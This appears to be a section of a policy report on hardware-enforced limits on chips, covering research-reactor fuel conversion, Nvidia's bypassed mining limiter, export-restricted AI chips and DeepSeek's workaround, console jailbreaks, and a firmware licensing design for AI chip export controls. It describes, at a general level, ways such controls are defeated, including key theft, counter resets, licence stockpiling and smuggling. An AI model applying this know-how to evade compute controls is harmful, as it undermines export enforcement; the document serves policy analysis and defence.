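Many research reactors of the 1950s and 1960s ran on uranium enriched to about 90 per cent or more, because it gave an intense source of neutrons in a small core. Their fresh fuel could also be used to make a bomb. From 1978 the United States led a programme to convert such reactors to fuel enriched to just below 20 per cent, the conventional boundary between low and highly enriched uranium. Ahmad and colleagues counted 20 reactors converted between 2001 and 2010. Hickey wrote in 2021 that about 220 research reactors were operating in 53 countries and that some still used fuel enriched to about 93 per cent.

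To convert a reactor, engineers change the material inside the fuel elements but keep the elements' shape and most of the rest of the reactor. An element with uranium enriched to 19.75 per cent needs about 4.7 times as much uranium as one at 93 per cent to hold the same amount of uranium-235, so the fuel must be denser. Many reactors could use existing types of fuel, but the operators of some powerful, compact reactors, such as FRM II near Munich, have had to wait for new ones. A converted reactor also makes some plutonium from the additional uranium-238. Ahmad and colleagues estimated 0.7 kilograms a year for a 20-megawatt reactor moderated by ordinary water, an amount much less dangerous than regular deliveries of weapon-grade fuel.

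Because the fuel elements keep their shape, little in the reactor itself prevents a return to highly enriched fuel. An operator who had suitable fuel could load it after a safety review, in principle during an ordinary refuelling. The obstacle is the scarcity of that fuel. Only a few countries make it, and the United States and Russia have taken back much of the old material from the reactors they supplied. Since 1992, American law has also allowed exports of highly enriched uranium only to reactors that cannot yet use a low-enriched alternative. A converted reactor can use one, so its operator no longer qualifies.

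This protection is much weaker in a country with its own centrifuges, as the Tehran Research Reactor shows. The United States supplied the reactor with highly enriched fuel, and Argentina provided a replacement core enriched to just under 20 per cent in the early 1990s. When that fuel ran low and Iran could not agree terms for buying more, it began enriching uranium to almost 20 per cent itself in 2010, citing the reactor's need for fuel. Reaching that level takes most of the work needed to enrich natural uranium to weapon grade. The conversion had removed bomb material from the reactor, but it later gave Iran a civilian reason to move closer to producing such material itself. Ahmad and colleagues had this risk in mind when they recommended 5 per cent fuel for Arak over 19.75 per cent, although the higher enrichment would have reduced plutonium production further.

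## Performance limits on chips already sold

In February 2021, Nvidia began selling graphics cards with code that held them to about half their full speed when mining cryptocurrency. Like Iran's centrifuges, the cards could physically exceed their limit. Their owners kept them at home or in a warehouse, faced no inspectors, and stood to make money by removing the limit. Nvidia dropped the limit after nearly twenty months, by which time outsiders had already defeated most of it.

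### How the mining limiter worked

Until September 2022, people could earn money by contributing computing power to the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which is called mining. A miner's computer fed guesses into a mathematical function called a hash until one produced an acceptable result, and the successful miner received new coins. Income therefore rose with the hash rate, the number of guesses per second, which miners count in millions (megahashes per second, or MH/s). Graphics cards were good at this work, and in early 2021 miners bought so many that gamers struggled to find any.

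Nvidia responded with a throttle in the driver, the program through which a computer's operating system controls the card. According to NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, the driver detected specific attributes of Ethereum's algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50 per cent. Ethereum mining was easy to recognise because, as Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, it consists almost entirely of fetching data from random places in the card's memory, unlike games and most other calculations. Smith had not seen the throttle slow anything else. A limit that had to recognise AI training would be harder to write, because training a model and using one both consist largely of matrix multiplications.

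The throttle was software in the driver. To stop owners from editing it out, the card accepted only drivers that carried Nvidia's digital signature. Nvidia spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo, quoted by TechPowerUp (2021), described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware. The firmware could check who had signed a driver, but not whether the driver still contained the throttle.

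Nvidia had commercial reasons for the limit as well as its stated wish to get cards to gamers. It launched a separate line of mining cards at the same time, which fetched higher prices. Smith notes that it also wanted to avoid a flood of used gaming cards when the mining boom ended. To serve these purposes, the limit only had to make gaming cards a poor purchase for most miners. The RTX 3060 was the first card with the limiter. Without it, the card could earn about $5 a day in March 2021 and so repay its $329 list price in about 66 days. At half the hash rate, that would have taken at least twice as long.

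### From launch to removal

The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia itself gave owners a way round the limiter by releasing a test driver, version 470.05, that lacked part of the throttling code. The driver was meant for developers and people who try out early versions of Windows, but the cards accepted it because it carried a genuine signature. Nvidia withdrew it, but Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, pointed out that copies were already circulating and that the driver had no expiry date. The release did less damage because industrial miners mostly used Linux, for which there was no such driver, and because some of the limiter's other checks still worked.

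In May 2021 Nvidia began making RTX 3060 cards with new firmware that blocked drivers older than a set version, a form of rollback protection. It also extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards and named it Lite Hash Rate, or LHR. Wuebbling wrote in Nvidia's announcement, *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, that cards people already owned were not affected, so anyone who had bought an RTX 3060 before May could keep using the faulty driver.

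The limiter on the new cards was fully effective for less than three months. In August 2021 a mining program called NBMiner raised the cards' hash rate from 50 per cent of the unrestricted level to between 68 and 70 per cent, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). Some miners used the rest of the card's capacity to mine a second currency at the same time. In March 2022 sellers on Goofish, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, offered custom cards that avoided the limiter altogether by using laptop chips, according to ForkLog's *Nvidia mining limiter bypassed on GPUs using a utility*.

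On 7 May 2022, just under a year after Nvidia announced the LHR cards, the mining company NiceHash said that its software could unlock them completely. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reported the claim the next day, and several outlets confirmed it in tests. The unlock worked only for mining Ethereum on Windows. It failed on two recent cards with a revised limiter, the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, but Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported soon afterwards that NiceHash had restored 90 per cent of their mining speed.

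| Card | With the limiter at 50% | After the partial bypass | After the full bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | 20–25 MH/s | – | About 50 MH/s |
| RTX 3060 Ti | About 30 MH/s | Up to 41 MH/s | About 60 MH/s |
| RTX 3080 (10 GB) | About 49 MH/s | – | About 98 MH/s |
| RTX 3080 Ti | About 60 MH/s | 80–88 MH/s | 110–117 MH/s |

These figures vary in reliability. Mann's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* reproduces NiceHash's own full rates for the first three cards, and the 41 MH/s is an estimate that TechSpot passed on. The throttled rate of the RTX 3060 comes from *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, and the other throttled rates are NiceHash's full rates halved. Reporters ran the software themselves on the RTX 3080 Ti and gave its rate before the unlock as 80 to 88 MH/s, which was already well above half speed because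 of the earlier partial bypass.

By then mining was losing its appeal. Ethereum's price had fallen to half its peak, and most cards would have needed close to a year to pay for themselves, according to Cibean's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*. In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining. The following month, Nvidia's new drivers for Windows and Linux stopped applying the limiter. Shilov's *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs* credits the discovery to a Reddit user, whose RTX 3080 Ti then mined at 112 to 113 MH/s without an unlocking tool. KitGuru complained in *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver* that Nvidia had not mentioned the change in its release notes.

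### The 2022 theft

In February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network. It claimed to have taken a terabyte of data and published 20 gigabytes, according to Deepwatch's *NVIDIA Confirms Data Was Stolen as Lapsus$ Takes Credit* (2022). Nvidia confirmed the loss of employee credentials and proprietary information. The group demanded that Nvidia remove the mining limiter. ThreatDown's *Nvidia, the ransomware breach with some plot twists* reprinted a message in which the group also threatened to publish Nvidia's chip designs unless the company made its drivers open source by 4 March.

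BeInCrypto reported that Lapsus$ also offered to sell miners a way around the limiter. The group apparently never published one, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* suggests that arrests stopped it from doing so. The limiter therefore kept working after the theft, and no public evidence connects the stolen files to NiceHash's unlock two months later.

The leak included two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, which Windows uses to check who produced a program. Criminals used them to make malware look like Nvidia software. Both certificates had expired, but ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* warned that this hardly reduced the danger. The leak was not known to include the separate keys Nvidia uses to sign firmware for its cards. Losing one of those keys would be much worse, because whoever held it could sign unrestricted firmware.

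The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB 2023) counted eight to ten known members of Lapsus$ in April 2022. The wider set of attackers it studied generally used well-known tools and tricked or bribed employees, and the board saw no case in which they used a previously unknown software flaw. Lapsus$ offered as much as $20,000 a week for access to some telephone companies. If a small group with these methods could enter Nvidia's network, the manufacturer may well be an easier target than the chip. This is a problem for any signature-based limit that has to hold against a state's intelligence service.

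### Why the limiter failed

An error by Nvidia first defeated the limiter, in under three weeks and at no cost to the miners. Nvidia could have prevented this by signing test drivers with a separate key that retail cards would reject, or by giving the drivers an expiry date. But even a careful manufacturer signs many releases over the life of a chip, and a single faulty one is enough to defeat a limiter.

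Outside analysis took longer, recovering 70 per cent of full speed in about three months and all of it in about a year. As with a typical firmware attack, almost all of the expense was the one-time cost F, since any owner could then download the result. NiceHash could spread F over all the miners who paid fees to use its service, so no single miner had to judge whether the research was worth the money. Nvidia also had little ability to repair the flaw, because NiceHash kept its method secret and an owner who liked the unlocked card had no reason to install a new driver.

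Nvidia deliberately removed the limit in October 2022 by releasing a new driver. It could do this for cards all over the world as easily as it had imposed the limit, because the driver controlled whether the limit applied. This is convenient if a limit turns out to be a mistake, but it also means that a government relying on such a limit depends on the manufacturer's willingness to keep it, or on its own power to compel the manufacturer.

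It is hard to say how much the limiter helped in the meantime. From August 2021 to May 2022, miners still lost about 30 per cent of a card's Ethereum speed unless they also mined a second currency. Shilov judged that the limiter "somewhat limited the appeal" of the cards. Nobody has measured how many more cards reached gamers as a result, and market data cannot show this because prices fell in 2022 along with the value of mining. A year's delay can be valuable when the activity it delays is about to decline, as Ethereum mining was, but there is less reason to expect AI training to decline.

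### Chips made slower for export

The American export rules of October 2022 covered chips that both reached a set calculating speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. To keep selling in China, the company brought out the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data more slowly, and then modified the newer H100 in much the same way to make the H800. A year later the US government dropped the data-exchange threshold and judged chips mainly on calculating speed, which barred both products. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the new rule.

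| Export chip | Counterpart | Data exchange with other chips | Calculating speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 (2022) | A100 | 400 GB/s instead of 600 | Unchanged |
| H800 (2023) | H100 | 400 GB/s instead of 900 | Unchanged for AI; greatly reduced for 64-bit numbers |
| H20 (2024) | H100 | 900 GB/s, unchanged | 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second instead of 989 trillion |

The H20 is about 85 per cent slower than the H100 at AI calculations, a far larger reduction than in the other two chips, but its memory is faster than the original H100's. A language model writes an answer one word or part of a word at a time, and the chip has to fetch much of the model from memory for each one. The H20 is therefore weak for training but quite good for running finished models.

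Nvidia has not published how it applied these reductions. Chip companies often make several products from one design by switching off parts of it at the factory, usually with fuses, and the numbers are consistent with that. The A100 has twelve data links and the H100 has eighteen, each carrying 50 GB/s, so the reduced speed of 400 GB/s equals eight links. The H20 has 78 active processing units, compared with the H100's 132, but this explains only part of its loss of speed. Each remaining unit also does AI calculations at about a quarter of the usual rate. In November 2022 Nvidia said that customers could not program the A800 to exceed the export threshold. This rules out an ordinary software setting, but is consistent with either blown fuses or locked firmware.

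Around 2010, some owners of AMD processors and graphics cards changed firmware or settings to reactivate parts that the factory had switched off. A limit set by blowing a fuse cannot be undone this way. No public report shows anyone restoring the missing speed of an A800, H800 or H20, which is a better record than the mining limiter's over a longer period.

Gaming cards and export chips should be compared with some caution, because millions of people could experiment with the cards, while export chips sit in the data centres of a few companies. Those companies would have good reason to keep a successful unlock secret, whereas NiceHash wanted customers. They also had less need to unlock the chips they had bought legally, because they could get computing power in other ways, including from smuggled chips. Users of the H800, at least, also found a way to do without the missing speed.

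### How DeepSeek worked around the H800

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 language model on 2,048 H800s, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Each server held eight chips, which exchanged data over NVLink, a fast connection that Nvidia had slowed for the export version. An InfiniBand network connected the servers. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek's engineers called the reduced NVLink speed a challenge for demanding workloads and described how they designed the model and its training around it.

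The engineers compensated partly with more network equipment. Each server had eight InfiniBand cards, one per chip, and each card could carry 50 GB/s in each direction. The NVLink figures add both directions together, so an H800 could send 200 GB/s to other chips in the same server, four times what it could send to another server. On an H100 the ratio would have been nine to one. The slower NVLink therefore had much less of a speed advantage over InfiniBand, and the engineers had to use the two connections together.

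The software did more, by reducing the traffic between chips. A model like V3 is too big for one chip, so several have to share the work, and the way they divide it determines how much data they exchange. In tensor parallelism, the chips split each matrix multiplication and combine their partial results before moving on. They do this repeatedly in every layer of the model, which requires very fast links. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training, which was possible only because its engineers had cut the model's memory use enough.

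They relied instead on arrangements that suited the hardware better. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips handles a run of consecutive layers and passes its results to the next group. V3's pipeline had sixteen stages. V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. This saved a great deal of calculation, but DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so the chips constantly had to send pieces of text to the chips that held the right experts.

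The engineers wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe to keep this traffic from slowing the training. The chips calculate on one part of the work while the data for another part travels between them. In an invented example, a step needs 10 milliseconds of calculation and 8 of data transfer. Done one after the other, these take 18 milliseconds, but overlapped they take 10. On a chip with twice the bandwidth, the transfer would take 4 milliseconds and the overlapped step would still take 10. As long as the transfer is shorter than the calculation, the slower link adds almost no time. DeepSeek reported that it could overlap both main kinds of traffic completely with calculation.

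The workaround used 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to move data, and it restricted each piece of text to experts on at most four servers. It also took skilled labour that an American competitor could have used elsewhere. No one has published the same training run on unrestricted H100s, so it is unknown how much the slower links still hindered DeepSeek. DualPipe would save time on an H100 as well, so not all of its benefit offsets the slower links. Even so, the full training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or some 57 days on the cluster, and produced a model that competed with leading American ones of late 2024.

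The slower links did not prevent large-scale use of the finished model either. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek ran V3 and its successor R1 on groups of 32 H800s that processed users' prompts and groups of 144 that generated the answers. Each chip could handle up to 9,213 prompt tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or 4,026 excluding text that the system had already processed and stored.

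No one tampered with the H800s. This was mostly what this report calls erosion, although the people subject to the limit produced the change in technology themselves. As with the mining unlock, others did not have to pay for the research again, because DeepSeek published its methods. The American government had stopped relying on data-exchange speed more than a year before the V3 report was published, but it could not apply the new rule to H800s already in Chinese data centres.

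The H800's other reduction, in the speed of 64-bit calculations, did not hinder DeepSeek. Scientists need 64-bit precision to simulate physical systems, including nuclear explosions. AI training mostly uses 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, so a limit on 64-bit calculations does little to restrict it, even if no one evades the limit.

### What game consoles add

Makers of game consoles have dealt with hostile owners for longer than makers of AI chips have. Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo design their consoles to run only software they have approved, but buyers can open the case and take as much time as they like. The table lists the first major public break of each of eight consoles. The breaks range from temporary control of the operating system to control of the chip from the moment it starts, so the times are only roughly comparable.

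| Console | On sale | First major public break | Time to break | Did the repair need new hardware? | Break published in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | November 2001 | May 2002 | 6 months | Yes | – |
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | February 2007 | 15 months | No, but an attack in 2011 led to hardware changes | October 2026 |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | January 2010 | 3 years 2 months | Yes, after Sony's signing key became known | – |
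| PlayStation 4 | November 2013 | December 2015 | 2 years 1 month | No | 2025 |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | 2026 | Over 12 years | Yes | 2026 |
| Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 13 months | Yes | – |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | October 2022 | 1 year 11 months | No | By October 2026 |
| Switch 2 | June 2025 | October 2026 (reported) | 16 months | Not known | October 2026 |

Seven of the eight were broken within about three years. The most relevant failure for AI chips may be that of the first Nintendo Switch, because Nvidia made its processor. In April 2018 the researcher Katherine Temkin and others published a flaw in the permanent code that the chip runs when it starts. No update could change that code, so Nintendo could protect only the consoles it had not yet made, and it had already sold more than 14 million. Sony made a worse error with the PlayStation 3 than Nvidia did with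 its faulty driver. A mathematical mistake in Sony's signatures let outsiders calculate the private key and sign whatever they liked.

The Xbox One lasted far longer. Jacobs's *Hacker unveils exploit that cracks the "unbreakable" Xbox One* reports that the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented the first public break of its hardware protection at a conference in 2026. A different researcher had published a flaw in part of the console's software in 2024, but Microsoft could repair that with an update. The weakness Gaasedelen found is again in the chip's permanent startup code, so Microsoft cannot repair it.

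Gaasedelen had to build his own measuring equipment, and anyone repeating the attack has to modify each console physically. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* reports that the attack works only on the original model, not the later One S and One X, and is unlikely to be repeated on a large scale. A Russian news item, iGuides' *Xbox One впервые взломали*, says that an attempt succeeds about once in a million starts. If each start took one second, a success would take more than eleven days on average. The success rate is unconfirmed, and refinements could raise it. Even so, the attack is a practical example of a high c, unlike the mining unlock, which anyone could download.

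An attack can also become easier long after the first break. The 2011 attack on the Xbox 360 required owners to open the console and solder in a small circuit board. In October 2026 a developer known as Grimdoomer released a break that needs only software and persists after the console is switched off (Rob, 2026, *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years*). That was far too late to matter commercially. AI chips also lose much of their value within several years, so a limit on them doesn't have to last twenty years.

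As at Yongbyon, the time a limit lasted is a poor measure of how hard it was to break, because people may not have been trying very hard for much of that time. Sony originally let PlayStation 3 owners install Linux. The hacking group fail0verflow argued in 2010 that this was why the console had gone unbroken for so long, and serious attacks did follow once Sony began to withdraw the feature. Hackers had less reason to attack the Xbox One, because Microsoft let owners run their own programs in a special mode from 2016 and most of the console's games also came out for ordinary computers. Sony seems to have given hackers more reason to attack the PlayStation 5. Barr's *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (2026) says that efforts to break it intensified after Sony announced that it would stop making discs for new games by 2028. TweakTown's *A jailbroken PS5 can now run original Xbox games* (2026)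 reported that by early October 2026 owners were using a break called Relapse to run games for rival consoles.

Console makers have one important advantage over a government limiting AI chips. They can tolerate many unlocked consoles, since, as Barr notes, most players lack the time or patience to unlock one. A company with 10,000 restricted AI chips could pay a team to unlock them, and each chip might be worth tens of thousands of dollars more to it unlocked, compared with a few hundred dollars for a whole console.

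Finding a flaw may also be getting easier. Mirchandani (2026) reports in *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* that somebody broke into the Switch 2 with help from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, although the result still has limitations and is not a "one-click hack". This is a single press report, and it does not establish how much of the work the tool did. But if AI tools can do a good share of such research, F will fall for older devices too, including those that went unbroken for a long time partly because few people were able to attack them.

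## Usage licences enforced by firmware

A usage licence limits how much a chip can run, whatever it is calculating, whereas Nvidia's mining limiter had to detect one kind of calculation before slowing it down. A licensed chip measures how much it has run. When it reaches the amount its licence allows, it stops until the owner supplies a new one. Researchers call this offline licensing. A licence is a small file, so staff can load it onto a chip that has no internet connection.

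### The proposals of January 2024

Two American research organisations outlined the scheme in the same month. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation divided it into a licence, a meter and a throttling action, according to O'Gara and colleagues, who include Kulp. The meter might measure arithmetic operations, energy, data sent to memory or time. The throttling action might slow one of the chip's functions or shut the whole chip down. In the version Ansari describes, a chip falls to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expires, so 10,000 unlicensed chips would do the work of 100 licensed ones.

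In the CNAS report, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers called for "operating licenses". The security module they proposed would let a chip work only with a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, much as some commercial programs need a product key. A government could withhold the key from an owner who had acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement or who refused a legally required check. They estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough. In the meantime, they suggested using firmware updates to add early versions of the licence to exported chips, as an extra precaution for sales to places with a high risk of diversion.

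Intel On Demand, a commercial precedent, required customers to buy licences to unlock certain chip functions, according to O'Gara and colleagues. But a customer who defeated that scheme would have gained only some extra features, while an owner who defeated a licence on AI chips could gain the use of a whole cluster. Intel's experience is therefore better evidence that a chip can enforce a licence than that the licence would survive a determined attack.

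*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design*, published by James Petrie in April 2024, set out a detailed design for firmware alone, which neither organisation did. Petrie wanted the simplest mechanism that chips already on the market could run, and he accepted weaker protection against physical attack to have it sooner.

### From start-up to shutdown

Each licence in Petrie's design states how many clock cycles it allows, which chip it is for, and its own number. A clock cycle is one tick of the electronic pulse that paces a processor. The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip then handles it as follows:

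1. Secure boot checks that the manufacturer signed the firmware. The licensing code is part of that firmware, so an owner who deletes it also invalidates the signature.
2. The firmware searches the chip's non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, for an unused licence.
3. The firmware checks the licence. The device identity must match the chip, and the licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before. The allowance must be a sensible figure (a negative number would fail). The signature must match the regulator's public key, which the firmware contains.
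4. If no licence passes, the chip sends an error message asking for one and refuses to compute anything. If one passes, the chip records its number and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

Requiring each new licence to have a higher number than the last one used saves memory, because the chip has to store only that last number. After using licence 41, for example, it accepts any higher number and rejects 41 and everything below it.

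Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they closely follow running time, which is easy to write into a regulation. A chip may also have several clocks, and firmware could compare them to detect tampering. The meter is crude, however, because it counts cycles the same way whether a chip is training a model, running one or waiting for data. That is acceptable if the regulator only wants to switch chips on or off. Petrie asked no more than this of the first version, so he thought it would be simpler to build than the mining limiter.

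The owner applies for licences by sending the regulator a list of device identities, by email in the simplest case. Petrie did not specify which body should decide on applications, but he argued against letting the manufacturer do so because it might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity. The manufacturer could still deliver approved licences from its existing servers.

### How often the regulator can say no

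Suppose a regulator issues licences for 10^15 cycles, and a chip runs at 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second (an assumed speed). Then

10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

If the chip ran at 1.2 gigahertz, the same licence would last about 9.6 days.

The length of a licence matters because the design has no way to cancel one once the chip has it. The regulator can only cut off a chip by declining to issue its next licence, so a stolen chip works until its current licence and any others the thief has for it run out. Short licences would give a regulator close control, but the chip has to store a record of every renewal, and secure memory is scarce.

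Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable for this record because an owner could restore an earlier copy of its contents, erasing the evidence that the licence had been used. Signing the record does not prevent this, since the old copy also has a genuine signature. Petrie proposes keeping the count in fuses, as rollback protection can do for firmware versions. Because blowing a fuse is permanent, the chip cannot overwrite one number with another and has to keep a tally, with one fuse for each licence. O'Gara and colleagues consider such a tally practical only for rare events that never reach a high count, such as licence activations.

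Petrie guessed that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If 100 are free and the chip must run continuously for five years (1,826 days), each licence has to last about 18 days. The next table repeats the calculation for other amounts of memory and for a working life of three years, which O'Gara and colleagues assume for AI chips.

| Free fuse bits | Licence length for a three-year life | Licence length for a five-year life |
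|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 days | 183 days |
| 30 | 37 days | 61 days |
| 100 | 11 days | 18 days |
| 300 | 3.7 days | 6.1 days |

With 100 bits and licences of 6.8 days, the chip would run out of fuses in under two years. It could record no more licences after that, even for an owner in good standing.

An 18-day licence can outlast a large AI training run. The cluster of 10,000 chips described earlier would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in just under twelve days, so an owner who had just loaded new licences could finish such a run before the regulator could intervene. With 6.8-day licences, the run would stop at about 59 per cent. Real clusters are less efficient, but a few hundred fuse bits can still determine whether licensing can interrupt a large training run or only prevent the next one.

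Restarts make the shortage of fuses worse. In the basic design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence, so it needs a new licence and another fuse. A chip restarted every week would use 100 fuses in 100 weeks, however long each licence was meant to last. To avoid this, the chip would have to save its meter reading in memory that it can rewrite but its owner cannot. O'Gara and colleagues suggest copying the reading to flash memory about once an hour, with a capacitor that holds enough charge for a last copy when the power fails. A firmware update can't add a capacitor or protected memory to a chip built without them.

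Petrie also described a version that needs no record of old licences. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a new random number, as in attestation, and the regulator signs and returns it. The regulator could make each licence as short as it liked, and owners could not stockpile licences. But the owner would have to reach the regulator at every restart, and a fault in the regulator's system could leave thousands of approved chips idle. Petrie offered this version for chips with no secure memory, but it may also suit chips with very little.

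### Weaknesses and defences

Petrie's paper lists ways an owner might defeat the scheme and suggests a defence for most of them. He does not estimate how many chips each attack could affect, so the last column of the table is based on how each attack works.

| Weakness | Defence | What remains exposed | Does it scale to thousands of chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered firmware | Secure boot rejects code the manufacturer has not signed | Flaws in secure boot itself | Yes, if software alone can exploit the flaw |
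| Old firmware without licensing | Rollback protection refuses it | Chips still set to accept the old version | Yes |
| Reusing a licence on the same chip | The chip records used licences in fuses | Chips that keep the record in rewritable memory | Possibly, but each chip's memory needs separate treatment |
| Copying a device identity, so that one licence serves many chips | Each chip has a unique identity that is very hard to change | Chips whose identity the owner can alter | Yes, if software can alter it |
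| Tampering with the meter | Several meters must agree, or the chip discards its remaining allowance | Attackers who falsify every meter consistently | Poorly, if each chip needs physical work |
| Avoiding the usage checks or disabling the halt | The chip makes the checks during operations it cannot do without | Depends on the design of the chip | Only if software can do it |
| Stealing the regulator's signing key | Several regulators must sign each licence | Theft of enough keys at once | Yes |
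| Stealing or misusing the manufacturer's signing key | Strict security at the manufacturer | Insiders who sign a doctored version | Yes |
| Stockpiling licences | The owner proves by attestation that the chip has used its earlier licences | Licences the regulator has already issued | Yes, but only until the stock runs out |

Attacks scale when their per-chip cost c is small. Petrie thought these were the most important to stop, and was less concerned about attacks that need expensive equipment and delicate work on each chip. He expected physical attacks to be hard to apply reliably to thousands of chips, but gave no cost figures.

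Key theft does the most damage, and stealing the manufacturer's key is worse than stealing the regulator's. A thief with the regulator's key could issue a licence for any chip whose identity was known, though if two of three regulators had to sign, the thief would need two keys. The manufacturer signs the firmware, which contains the regulator's public key, so anyone with the manufacturer's key could sign a version that trusted a different regulator or had no licensing in it. Adding more regulators would not prevent this. Thieves broke into Nvidia by ordinary means in 2022, though they are not known to have taken its firmware keys.

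Meter tampering may be easier on existing chips than the table suggests. Petrie mostly had in mind physical interference, such as attaching something to the signal wires. The H100 already counts operations, memory accesses and power use, but Ansari points out that its counters are for debugging and can be accessed through firmware interfaces. According to O'Gara and colleagues, users can reset such counters directly on current chips. If a licensing scheme relied on these counters without first locking them, a software attack with a very low c could defeat it.

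The defence against stockpiling licences also has a gap. Petrie's minimal licence has no expiry date, so if a chip stayed switched off for a year while its owner collected a 6.8-day licence every week, the owner would have almost a year of running time in reserve. Attestation prevents this, because the regulator can see that the chip has not used its earlier licences and can withhold the next. However, an honest owner needs at least one spare, or the chip may halt in the middle of a job and hold up every other chip working on it. With 18-day licences, a chip with one in use and one spare could run for up to 36 days after the regulator decided to stop issuing them. O'Gara and colleagues propose a secure clock that keeps real time, so that licences could expire on a set date. An attacker might try to slow the clock. Like the capacitor, the clock would also have to be in the hardware from the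 start.

Smugglers could also evade the scheme without modifying the chip. A licence is tied to a specific chip but not to a location, so a smuggled chip could keep running if somebody kept applying for its licences under false pretences. This would cost little per chip and require no technical skill. Petrie proposes random inspections, with the regulator refusing further licences for any chips found missing. The scheme therefore makes smuggling harder mainly where inspectors can visit the buyer or the chip can prove its location.

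### Chips already sold

Firmware licensing is attractive because it could work on chips that customers already have. The factory would load the licensing firmware onto new chips and set rollback protection to block older versions. Owners of existing chips would have to install an update that only makes their chips depend on someone else's permission.

Petrie suggested that a government could compel owners to update where it had the legal power and use incentives elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs American export controls, could make the update a condition of favourable treatment for future purchases, and the manufacturer could make it a condition of the warranty. These incentives should work on a large cloud company that buys new chips every year. They would have little effect on someone who already holds smuggled chips, has no valid warranty and does not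 apply for export licences. A retrofit would reach cooperative owners first and might never reach the others.

An owner who agrees has to install the new firmware and raise the minimum version that the chip will accept. Without the second step, the owner could reinstall the old, unrestricted firmware at any time. Petrie therefore wanted owners to prove by attestation that they had raised the minimum. He did not know whether existing attestation reports include that value, but hoped that manufacturers could add it if not.

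Later mistakes by the manufacturer recreate the same problem. If a version with licensing turns out to have a flaw, a chip will go on accepting that version until its owner raises the minimum version past it. The regulator could refuse new licences to any chip that had not made this change, and honest owners would then comply within one licence period, but an owner already using the flaw would no longer need licences. Petrie advised testing each version thoroughly before release, and Nvidia's faulty mining driver shows how easily a flawed release can slip through.

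Existing chips may also lack the necessary hardware. Petrie relied on a product brief in which Nvidia says that the H100 NVL, a version of the H100, has secure boot, rollback protection and a way to revoke keys. Rollback protection needs some secure memory, so he inferred that the chip had all the essential features, but he could not tell how much of that memory was free. According to the brief, a separate security component checks the graphics processor's firmware before letting it start. O'Gara and colleagues warn in general that an attacker may find weaknesses where components connect, without altering the AI chip itself, and they suggest that components should refuse to work with others they do not recognise. It is unclear whether the H100 has such a check.

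Petrie wanted independent auditors and researchers to try to break the system before governments relied on it, with rewards for those who reported flaws privately. Manufacturers might pay the rewards, or the government might relax export controls on chips in which nobody found a serious flaw. The CNAS report likewise proposed a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of AI chips already on sale. The prize could be offered without any licensing firmware, and the results would help show whether a retrofit was worth attempting.

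### What became of the forecast

Petrie guessed in April 2024 that engineers could build a firmware-only proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. In the best case, he wrote, licensing could reach new and previously sold chips within twelve months. He acknowledged that the work was hard to estimate because chipmakers do not publish the relevant details of their designs.

The twelve months ended in April 2025. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of any manufacturer building or testing such licensing on an AI chip, although a company could have done so privately. In April 2026 Ansari listed hardware-enforced licensing among mechanisms that still require research and development, a category for plausible ideas with no working prototype. But Ansari judged that licensing based on the commercial security features already in chips needs engineering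 and no fundamental research. That is close to Petrie's view, so the missed date does not show that he misjudged how hard the engineering is. Perhaps nobody with access to the firmware tried.

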